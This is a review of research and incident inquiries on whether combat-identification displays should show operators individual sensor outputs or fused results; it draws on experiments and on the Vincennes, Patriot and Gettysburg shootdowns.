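These results are often relevant to weapons, but they only indirectly support showing operators the sensor outputs. A status display can itself be the product of automated processing, as in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, where the information came from what they call a smart icing system. In combat identification, the closest equivalent of a status display is the fused result "hostile", and the equivalent of a command is "engage". The experiments are a reason to show operators an identification instead of an instruction to fire. They do not test whether operators would do better still if they saw the radar, IFF and camera outputs behind the identification.

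Rules of engagement can also turn status information into a recommendation. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, a score of 85 per cent described a track's likely identity, but the 80 per cent rule made it a recommendation to attack. A status display may therefore do little to reduce automation bias if the rules attach an action to every score.

The more recent *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) suggests that recommendations can work together with continuous support, which helps pilots gather and assess information as they go. It compared the two in an experiment in which 32 professional pilots had to decide on diversions (landing somewhere other than the planned airport). Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also had recommendations. Some of this benefit was fragile because the pilots' reasoning could be interrupted. Pilots choosing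 an airport also usually have more time than operators identifying an approaching missile.

### What people remember from a fused display

An operator may need information after it has left the screen, for example when a display fails or another task interrupts. Waldron and colleagues tested whether fused information is harder to remember. Participants estimated the positions of one to three fixed points on a map. They used radars on their own aircraft and on a companion aircraft flying ten nautical miles away, each of which gave a direction but no distance.

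The separate display showed the bearings from both aircraft as lines, which were visible for two seconds in every ten, and participants had to work out which crossings marked a real location. On the fused display, software combined the bearings and marked each estimated position with a small square that stayed on the screen.

In the first experiment, six experienced pilots used a realistic cockpit simulator. During the flight, they placed locations more accurately with the fused display than with the separate display when there were two or three locations, but not when there was only one. Five minutes after each flight, they marked the locations on a paper map from memory, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Accuracy had dropped significantly for locations seen on the fused display, but not for those seen on the separate display.

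The researchers repeated the experiment with 42 students and a simpler simulator, and removed small differences in how the two displays calculated positions. At the end of the flight, the average error was about 39 per cent smaller with the fused display. After the delay, the average error was again equal for the two displays.

Accuracy fell more with the fused display than with separate bearings because it started higher, and people remembered the position equally well with both. Operators who need the position only while it is on the screen should therefore use the fused display, but it makes no difference for those who must recall the position later.

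The first two experiments could not show whether fusion or constant visibility caused the forgetting, because the separate lines also disappeared between updates. In a third experiment, 80 students used only the fused display, with squares that stayed on the screen for some students and came and went for others. Students who saw the squares for only two seconds in every ten remembered the locations better after 90 seconds than those who saw them all the time, and were no less accurate during the flight. Hiding the squares for two seconds in every ten improved accuracy during the flight but not recall.

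This suggests that people remember less when they know they can look again. A panel that permanently shows every sensor output might have the same effect. Hiding information to prevent this is risky, as Waldron and colleagues acknowledge, because the operator may need it while it is hidden. They tested memory for positions on a map, which may differ from memory for an aircraft's identity or for which sensor supported that identification.

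### A confidence figure and the evidence behind it

Operators can use a confidence figure to judge how far to believe a result, and they can examine evidence directly. Both can make them more cautious, but they help with different problems.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid for infantry that queries transponders worn by friendly soldiers. If it gets no reply, the aid reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy or a friend without a working transponder. In simulated combat, 24 participants used the aid at different levels of reliability. The half who were told the level adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the half who were not.

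In a simulated combat task, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011, *Beyond Identity*) found that participants relied on an automated identification aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the display showed them separately.

In both experiments, participants' general policy for responding to the aid improved, but they had no more evidence about the person in front of them. The improvement matters when reliability changes between missions, because operators who don't know about the change may use a policy that suited the last mission. But knowing that "unknown" means an enemy four times out of five does not help a soldier recognize the one person in five who isn't an enemy.

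A graded alert is a simple form of confidence figure, and the evidence for it is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe compared their two-level alert with a three-level alert that added a middle level for aircraft close to the three-mile limit. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with the three-level alert when the tracking task was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. Across the two experiments, they found no benefit from the third level. They also describe earlier work by Sorkin and colleagues that found roughly the opposite pattern, with a graded alert improving responses when the other task was difficult.

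Seeing the sensor outputs might help an operator even when the confidence score is accurate. Suppose a system gives 100 tracks a score of 85 per cent, and 85 of them are hostile. An operator who accepts all 100 makes 15 mistakes. Suppose also that the sensors disagree on 20 of these tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and agree on the other 80, of which 75 are hostile. An operator who can see the disagreement knows that those 20 tracks need a closer look and that about 94 per cent of the rest are hostile.

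Better software could provide much of this benefit without displaying every sensor. It could give tracks with conflicting sensors a score of 50 per cent and the others a score of 94. The operator would then have an accurate warning but would still not know which sensor disagreed. An experiment that compares a fused score with full sensor outputs therefore needs a third group that sees the better score but no sensor outputs. Otherwise, researchers could credit the sensor display with an improvement that came from the more accurate score.

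Seeing a weak sensor could also make operators distrust the strong ones. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a "pull-down effect", in which distrust of one component spreads to the whole system. But experienced fighter pilots in the study could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that experience can limit the effect. Drones may be easier to judge than sensors, because a pilot can often see a drone fail, while a faulty sensor may produce a reading that looks normal.

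### Checking a machine's detections against an image

In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, De Maio and Becker (1994) studied aviators who could check a machine's detections against a picture of each target. Twelve Apache attack helicopter pilots had to search an area for military vehicles and send a list of what they found. The helicopter rose from behind cover to scan the area.

The pilots used three systems. With the manual one, they steered an infrared camera and found the vehicles themselves. The two aided systems scanned the area and suggested targets automatically, one using the infrared camera alone and the other combining it with radar. The pilot had to accept or reject each suggestion, which came with a small infrared image and an automatic label. The helicopter could go back behind cover while the pilot decided.

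The aided systems mainly improved safety, by cutting the helicopter's average exposure from 258 seconds with the manual system to between 37 and 61 seconds, depending on the settings. Pilots missed 42 of 3,095 targets overall, and the miss rate did not differ between systems. They accepted slightly fewer false targets with the fused system.

Pilots showed little sign of accepting the system's suggestions blindly. Most of the false targets they put on their lists were wrecked vehicles, which look like working ones. Suggestions of things that looked nothing like a vehicle, such as a rock or a cow, did not sway them.

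This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors when they can see what it has found. But the conditions were favourable. The vehicles were stationary and stood out clearly in the infrared image, pilots had to respond to every suggestion, and they could take their time behind cover. The display also showed an image, which people can judge directly, rather than a radar's classification or a set of probabilities. With the fused system, pilots checked the combined result against one of its two sensors. De Maio and Becker had no group that received labels without images, so they could not measure how much the images helped.

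Pilots were less thorough in looking for targets the system had missed. More than half of the targets missed with the aided systems had never appeared on the pilot's screen, because the computer had not detected them and the pilot had not opened the part of the scan that contained them. To search for missed targets, pilots had to step through as many as 92 camera frames, which they found slow and monotonous. In De Maio and Becker's examples, pilots were assigned an area of 270 square degrees. They viewed between 48 and just over 100 square degrees with the aided systems, and between 150 and more than 400 with the manual system.

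A more sensitive setting left fewer targets unseen but produced more false detections and longer reviews. At the sensitive setting, the simulation was set to give about 20 false detections per scan with the infrared system and 4.5 with the fused system. As a result, pilots finished their lists about 50 seconds, or roughly 20 per cent, sooner with the fused system than with either of the others. The researchers assumed that fusion would produce fewer false detections and measured how much time that saved, so the experiment does not show that real fusion would be as accurate.

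Showing the sensor outputs for each detected track would not have helped with the targets that never reached the screen. If every sensor misses an aircraft, or the software discards a weak detection before it creates a track, the operator has no track or fused result to examine. Pilots with the manual system were less exposed to this problem because they searched the scene themselves, but their helicopters stayed in view of the enemy at least four times as long.

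## Incidents in which crews acted on a wrong identification

Inquiries into shootdowns describe decisions crews made under real threat, with more at stake than in any simulator. In the main cases, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in 2024. Testing the argument for showing sensor outputs requires knowing, for each case, what the sensor outputs were, how the system classified the aircraft, what the crew's screens showed, and whether seeing the outputs would plausibly have changed the decision.

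These incidents are a poor sample for deciding what operators need to see, because inquiries study failures. If a crew notices that one sensor's reading conflicts with the others and holds fire, nobody reconstructs what each operator saw. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that American forces in the Persian Gulf issued 150 radio challenges in the month before the Vincennes incident, only two of them to airliners, but it covers in detail only the encounter that went wrong.

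Each incident also had several causes. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the British jet, including the classification rules, the crew's training and the aircraft's route. Correcting any one of several factors might have saved the aircraft, so an inquiry cannot measure how much the display contributed.

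### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis radar and weapon-control system recorded sensor data on tape, so investigators could compare it with what the crew believed.

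The radar data showed a steady climb from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit. The ship's main IFF system received only a Mode III reply with the code 6760, which the control tower had assigned to the flight. This was weak evidence of an airliner, because military aircraft use Mode III too. The receivers that detect radar emissions picked up nothing, which fit both a fighter with its radar off and an airliner whose weather radar pointed the wrong way for the ship to detect it.

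One reading conflicted with this picture. An operator at a separate IFF console saw a reply with the code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The ship's intelligence linked this code to Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner did not transmit in Mode II. The investigators concluded that the operator had selected the aircraft at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The console accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not change as the target moved, so it kept accepting replies from the airfield while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

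The crew, not Aegis, identified the airliner as a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify aircraft types. Under standing orders, the crew labelled every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The IFF operator then announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. The tag, which could hold only 24 characters, did not show the captain that the identification was based on a reply the main IFF system had never received.

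The captain, Will Rogers, and his advisers sat in front of four large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout at individual consoles. Rogers did not normally use his readout, because he considered the operators better trained to read it. His large screen was set to the gunboat battle. Another screen showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 nautical miles wide. The aircraft was less than four miles from the centreline, but Rogers took this as evidence that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had seen kept to the middle.

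### How the crew saw a descent

In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, he heard that the aircraft was losing altitude, but the tapes show that it never descended. The table compares the recorded altitudes with what crew members later told investigators.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet |
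| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |

The first two recollections are too high and the later ones too low. Someone who believed that the aircraft had been at 12,000 feet, and then correctly read 11,000, would have concluded that it was descending. Some of these recollections may be errors of memory. Investigators traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the falling wreck, which passed that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. They also thought the operator who made most of the reports might have confused altitude with distance when reading his display, or called out distances that others took for altitudes.

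A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and the ships' data link then changed this to 4131. About three minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away, and someone on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds. The jet's speed was 448 knots, and the IFF operator later recalled 445 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. The similar speeds may be a coincidence. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no other aircraft had carried the number 4131.

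Navy medical experts proposed a psychological explanation they called scenario fulfilment. Once the operator who reported the descent was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. He repeated his reports whenever the voice circuit was free and was shouting by the end. Three other crew members supported his belief that the altitude was falling, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached it independently.

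The officer who advised Rogers on air threats did not check the readout in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Another officer struggled with the steps for authorizing a missile, while a colleague pressed a button more than 20 times that could not work until those steps were complete. Neither of them was likely to compare sensor outputs at that moment.

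The Vincennes incident is partly a counterexample to the argument for showing operators sensor outputs. Several people could see the correct data but misread or ignored them. They would probably have done the same with an extra panel of numbers at each console.

But some people did use the separate readings well. One officer watched the aircraft climb slowly through 8,000 to 9,000 feet, stood up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. He had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held off for more than a minute because the ship had detected no radar emissions that matched an F-14.

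The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft from its IFF code as a regular Iranian passenger flight. The ship's captain judged that it was no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and would not pass close to the Sides. He therefore made a better judgement from similar sensor data, but the comparison is rough because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

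### Whether a better display would have saved Flight 655

The senior officers who wrote and reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the ship's computer system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

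The evidence partly supports Crowe's argument. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry lists 16 reasons for the decision to fire, including the unanswered radio warnings, the aircraft's direct course towards the ship and recent intelligence about Iranian plans. It found that the captain's information conflicted with the data in the ship's computers on two points, the Mode II reply and the descent. Without the "F-14" tag, the track would still have been "assumed enemy" because it came from Iran. A fuller display would have removed two reasons to fire, but would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner.

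Even so, the reported descent was the newest and most alarming information Rogers received, and it arrived only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided. If his large screen had shown the aircraft climbing, he would have had reason to doubt the shouted reports and would plausibly have delayed his decision. It is less certain that this would have prevented the shootdown, because he also believed his missiles became less effective inside ten miles.

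Displaying only the Mode II reply, as "IFF: Mode II, 1100", would have made matters worse by adding another apparent source for the wrong identification. The crew needed to know that the console had been picking up signals from the airfield, and that repeated queries to the aircraft brought only Mode III replies.

The recommended changes address both problems. Fogarty proposed an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to keep the IFF console's range setting on the selected track. Crowe suggested marking tracks as ascending or descending, so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays of approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

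The recorded data also contradicted the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first announced that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The inquiry found that it was climbing and flying more slowly than that.

### A Tornado that a Patriot classified as a missile, 2003

The 2003 Patriot incidents resemble automated combat identification more closely than the Vincennes incident does, because the computer itself produced the wrong classification. On the night of 22 March, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

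The battery's two main sources of information about the aircraft were its radar, which showed a flight path descending towards the battery, and its IFF interrogator, which got no reply. The interrogator's encrypted Mode 4 was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate to the crew. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

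The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The computer's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the board of inquiry wanted much narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot operators generally saw "the computers' conclusions" as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the track by IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed.

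Showing the radar and IFF outputs separately might have kept a crew from counting the same evidence twice. The computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the characteristics for recognizing a hostile missile. A crew that saw the missile symbol, sent a query and got no answer could easily have taken the silence as independent confirmation. Separate outputs would not have revealed a conflict, because the readings were compatible with each other and with the computer's conclusion.

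A display could also have distinguished "no reply in Mode 4" from "no Mode 1 codes loaded", which would have shown the crew that half of the check was missing. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But loading them might not have saved this aircraft, since there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during its mission.

The track's history might have been more useful. The Tornado's flight path fitted the missile criteria only as it began its descent, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. A crew that could see how recently the classification had changed would have had a reason to wait a few seconds, though if the target had been a real missile, the delay might have killed them.

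Information from outside the battery would probably have helped most. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board considered that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. A panel limited to the battery's own sensors could not have shown that wider picture.

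### The American jet and the trust in Patriot

In the second incident, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, warns in its unclassified summary that investigators often have too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. The summary does not explain what each sensor reported about this jet.

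Whether sensor outputs would have helped therefore depends on where the error arose. If the radar tracked the jet correctly and the software misclassified it, the jet's displayed speed and path might have led the crew to doubt the classification. If the radar track itself was wrong, displaying the radar output would only have repeated the error, and the crew would have needed another sensor to contradict it. Some evidence suggests that false tracks occurred during the war. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports that Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described targets that "didn't exist at all" and friendly aircraft that appeared as ballistic missiles. This is a journalist's account of one battery, and it does not establish what happened to the F/A-18.

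According to Hawley, operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training. Crews could therefore still believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. They learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army inquiry called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

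Hawley calls the result automation bias, but traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operators who do not know how a system fails have little reason to check the sensor outputs behind its conclusions, and may not know what to look for if they do. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

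The crews had some reason to trust the system, because it seldom caused a disaster. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, two shootdowns would amount to one fatal error per million. But American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know this percentage, but nobody could have calculated it until after the war. Even this figure leaves out any false targets the crews decided not to engage.

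The board found three shortfalls: poor IFF performance, weak sharing of information between air-defence systems, and Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software". It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. These findings support letting operators see more of what the system is doing, but they do not show that separate sensor outputs would have been the right addition. Rearranging the display also could not have supplied the information that was missing because of poor IFF performance and weak sharing between systems.

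In another incident in the same war, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

Janes reports that the US Navy released the findings of its investigation into the Gettysburg shootdown on 4 December 2025, along with those on three other incidents during the same deployment of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman.

On 22 December 2024, jets were returning to their carrier after attacking Houthi targets in Yemen. The crew of the USS Gettysburg mistook one of them, an F/A-18F Super Hornet, for an incoming missile and shot it down (The Washington Times, 2025). A second missile from the ship narrowly missed another Super Hornet and fell into the sea. Nobody died or suffered a major injury (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025).

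The crew had good reason to expect missiles. The carrier group had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier, and the Houthis had answered its first attack with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Crew members said the Houthi response came sooner than expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. As in the Patriot incidents, people expecting missiles mistook friendly aircraft for them. A returning jet flies towards the ships or batteries that protect its base, so its direction of flight is weak evidence that it is a threat.

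The 152-page report describes a rapid series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Janes also mentions a lack of integrated training. These findings explain why the crew was poorly prepared, but they don't include which sensor reading first suggested a missile, how the ship's computers processed it or how it appeared on the screens. They are too general to establish whether displaying each sensor's output separately would have changed the decision.

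If one sensor was working and contradicted the others, showing its output might have stopped the launch. If the equipment that should have identified the jets as friendly had failed, its panel would have been blank. A blank panel helps only if the crew can tell whether the sensor is broken or has found no friendly aircraft. The Tornado's crew died after a similar confusion, when the battery treated the lack of a reply from a faulty transponder as evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

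Navy officials said all four incidents were preventable despite the pressure of combat (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). That judgement covers training, equipment and command as well as displays, and does not single out any one remedy.

### Outdated data and the Minab strike

Sensor outputs can also mislead when compared with old information about a target. In February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, among other causes, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so outdated intelligence is not yet an official explanation.

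If those reports are right, a display that showed each source separately might not have exposed the error. Several sources can agree because they all depend on the same old record, and an operator would need to see the record's age to know that their agreement was weak evidence.

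## Laying out sensor outputs, conflict and uncertainty

Four sensor outputs for each of forty tracks come to 160 readings, and an operator also needs to know how old and how reliable each one is. Operators may not use all of this information even if it is on the screen. On the Vincennes, the officer advising the captain on air threats had the airliner's correct altitude in front of him but relied on shouted reports. Designers therefore have to decide which details to show, where and when.

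### What to show with each sensor output

A label such as "emitter detection: hostile" gives an operator little to judge it by. Six details matter for each output:

- the class it supports, which may differ in kind from the fused identity (an engine signature can support "fighter" without supporting "enemy")
- the strength of that support
- the uncertainty, or how much of its belief the sensor leaves uncommitted
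- the age of the data, and whether the track has come close to another one since
- the health of the sensor, including whether it is offline or lacks the codes it needs
- the origin of the report, and whether another output depends on the same evidence

Forty tracks with four sensors each produce 960 items, compared with 24 for a single track. This is a strong reason to show the full set for only one selected track at a time.

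Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, lists many ways to show uncertainty, including blurred or faded symbols, animation, sound, notes that pop up under the cursor, and added marks such as error bars. Much of the research it reviews is about whether these techniques are technically feasible. Blurring seems a poor choice for combat identification, because a blurred symbol could mean that either the aircraft's position or its identity is uncertain.

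### No evidence and evidence against

Suppose a display has one bar per sensor, and the bar's length shows the sensor's belief that an aircraft is hostile. A camera looking into fog produces no bar, and a camera with a clear view of an airliner produces almost none, although its image is strong evidence that the aircraft is not hostile. A bar with three parts, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, lets the operator distinguish the two cases.

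Silence from an IFF transponder is harder to classify. Suppose that 95 per cent of friendly aircraft answer a query and no hostile aircraft does. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one, so it is strong evidence against "friendly". If 30 per cent of friendly transponders are failing, a missing reply is only about three times as likely from a hostile aircraft. If the interrogator is offline, silence is equally likely from both and is not evidence either way. The display therefore needs separate messages for "queried, no reply", "not queried" and "offline". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also needed a message for "codes not loaded".

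### Discounting and explanation in the Horizon sonar aid

*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 1997) describes Horizon, a prototype decision aid for submarine sonar teams that combines evidence from sonar, radar, the periscope and intelligence reports. Some of this evidence concerns attributes, such as the number of diesel engines, which Horizon links to the classes of vessel that have them. The results window lists the evidence for and against each possible identity, and the share that supports neither.

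Before fusing the reports, Horizon can discount each one according to the user's confidence in its source. The user rates the source as certain, probable or possible. The software then moves 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the report's belief to the full set of possibilities, which means "it could be any of them".

Discounting is partly meant to avoid Zadeh's paradox, in which one sensor points to an airliner and the other to a friendly transport, yet Dempster's rule identifies the target as an enemy fighter with certainty. If the user rates both sensors as "probable", the same rule gives 44 per cent each to the airliner and the transport, 11 per cent to the full set of possibilities, and less than 1 per cent to the enemy fighter.

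Discounting can also make a weak result inconclusive. Mansell suggests training operators to repeat the fusion without discounting when that happens. This is risky, because operators who can choose between two settings may keep the one that gives the answer they expected.

Horizon also explains its conclusions by drawing a red link from the most influential report to the result and naming the most and least influential reports in a text window. In Mansell's example, the red link leads to an eyewitness account. A user who doubts the witness can discount or remove the account and recalculate. This "what if" function would suit combat identification, since an operator's next step often depends on whether the result would hold without one sensor. However, Horizon measures influence by how much information each report contributes, regardless of whether the other reports agree with it, so the red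 link may lead to a report that agrees with the majority while another report contradicts it.

Users of Horizon have to recognize for themselves when reports share a source, such as two intelligence reports that quote the same person, and the software has a separate rule for fusing these reports. According to Mansell, independence is not a serious concern for most sources but is often difficult to establish for intelligence reports. Mansell tested Horizon on a limited set of synthetic data and reports no comparison of operators' decisions with and without it.

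### Proximity compatibility

Operators who see both levels must combine readings to see whether the sensors agree, and must sometimes read one sensor without distraction from the others. The proximity compatibility principle holds that displays relevant to the same task should be close together in what the review *Proximity compatibility principle* calls "perceptual space", while information used separately should be easier to tell apart.

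Displayed values can be "close" because they are near each other, share a colour or belong to one object. An integral display shows several values as features of a single object, such as the height and width of a rectangle. The rectangle also has an emergent feature, its area, which depends on both values. A separable display gives each value its own element, such as a bar.

*Stimulus Integrality in Displays of System Input-Output Relationships* (Carswell and Wickens, 1984) compared two kinds of display in a task that resembles looking for a faulty sensor. Twenty-four people monitored systems in which two inputs determined one output. They detected failures faster when a triangle represented all three values than when three bars did.

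*The Integration of Complex Information from Auditory and Visual Channels Under Stress* (Wickens, 1990) describes an experiment by Zhang that used information about a possibly hostile threat in a simulated flight. People combined two values fastest when the values formed the height and width of a rectangle, more slowly with two separate bars, and slowest with one bar whose height showed one value and whose colour showed the other. When they had to read a single value, the order reversed. The displays made no significant difference to accuracy.

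Distance on the screen matters less than the name "proximity compatibility principle" suggests. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) reports experiments in which people either judged the likelihood of a stall from several flight indicators or recalled the value of one. Giving the indicators the same colour helped people combine them, while giving each its own colour helped them recall a single value. Moving the indicators closer together helped with neither task, but irrelevant items nearby made both harder. This suggests that keeping other tracks' data away from a track's sensor readings matters more than placing those readings close together.

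Later research weakened the case for object displays. *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance* (1989) reports two studies in which a bar graph was better than an object display for combining information when the bars had a strong emergent feature matched to the task. The researchers could not replicate or generalize the earlier advantage of object displays. Four bars whose tops line up when the sensors agree would have such an emergent feature, because one short bar would break the line.

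Another option is to keep the bars and add the computed result. *A comparison of the augmented bar display and the object display* found that people can combine values better when a bar graph includes the extra information an object display provides. The augmented bars served both tasks well, if designers knew in advance which statistic the decision required. A fused identification is such a statistic, so the finding gives some laboratory support for showing it beside the sensor outputs. But when the fused result is wrong, the bars help only if the operator compares it with them.

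### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Cost in time and attention | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs always visible | No action to open them, but constant clutter and slower search | Giving a poor sensor too much weight |
| Fused result with drill-down | Very little until the operator opens the details, then several seconds per track | Accepting the fused result unchecked |
| Details that open when sensors conflict | An interruption each time | Taking a closed panel as proof of agreement |
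| One graphic whose shape changes with disagreement | A glance to notice a change, longer to read one sensor | Mistaking what caused the change |

Displaying every output all the time recreates the clutter that led fighter designers to adopt fusion. It also encourages operators to combine the data themselves instead of leaving that to the software. Gertman (2009), in *Human Factors and Data Fusion as Part of Control Systems Resilience*, warns that people with unfused data may cycle through it and do this, with large differences between individuals. Two operators could then identify the same target differently from the same screen.

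Keeping the outputs in view makes more sense for a single track. Jang and Schunn (2012), in *Performance Benefits of Spatially Distributed Versus Stacked Information on Integration Tasks*, found that 111 students combined information faster from sources placed side by side than from sources stacked so that only the top one was fully visible. A panel that shows the outputs of four sensors at once should therefore be quicker to use than four overlapping windows.

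Drill-down keeps the screen clear by hiding the sensor outputs until the operator asks for them. Duggan, Banbury and colleagues (2004), in *Too much, too little or just right*, raised four questions about fused displays:

1. How should a display present the certainty of fused information?
2. How much does it cost the operator to drill down?
3. How far does fusion discourage people from changing their interpretation of a situation?
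4. Does fusion reduce or worsen the effects of an interruption?

It is easy to underestimate how long it takes to check the details behind fused results. If opening and reading one track's details takes four seconds, checking forty tracks takes 160 seconds, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 40 kilometres in that time. An operator who has time for only four tracks must choose which to open, but the fused results don't show which ones contain conflicts. Four tracks chosen at random will on average include a tenth of the conflicts.

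Even a tiny amount of extra effort to see information changes people's behaviour. Waldron and colleagues cite an experiment by Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz in which people relied more on memory when they had to move their head, rather than only their eyes, to see information. An operator who has to press a button to see sensor outputs may similarly rely on what they remember from a minute ago, even though the readings have since changed.

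Fusion could make operators less likely to reinterpret the sensor data. If they see the word "hostile" before they check the individual outputs, they may read an ambiguous one as support for it, much as the Vincennes crew interpreted altitude reports to fit their belief that a fighter was attacking. After an interruption, a fused result lets operators resume quickly but hides what changed while they were away. Marking the readings that have changed since the operator last looked might help with both problems.

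Software can open a details panel automatically when the sensors conflict, but its designer has to decide how much conflict should trigger it. Suppose four independent sensors each classify aircraft as hostile or not hostile, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. They will disagree on 34 per cent of tracks, or about 14 out of forty. Operators would probably learn to close most of these panels unread. If the panel opened only when the sensors split two against two, it would open for about two tracks in forty, but the operator would get no warning when one sensor was right and the other three were wrong. With independent errors, that happens on only about one track in 280. It would happen more often if a single jammer or a mix-up between tracks misled several sensors at once, which is when an operator most needs to know about the dissenting sensor.

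A closed panel can also be misleading because the sensors may appear to agree when only one has reported, or when the same report has arrived three times. A small counter of independent sources beside the fused result would reduce this risk.

A graphic that changes shape when sensors disagree does not require anyone to choose a threshold. With four sensors, for example, it could be a cross with one arm per sensor. A point on each arm shows how strongly that sensor supports "hostile", and lines join the points. When all four sensors give equal support, the lines form a square. When one gives much less, its corner moves toward the centre and the shape is no longer square.

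Operators would have to judge the symmetry of this shape and ignore its size, because four readings of 0.60 enclose the same area as three of 0.80 and one of 0.10. The corner also disappears when a sensor is offline, so operators could mistake missing evidence for evidence against the identification. An offline sensor therefore needs a different mark, such as a dashed arm with no point.

### The Delft experiment on sensor failures

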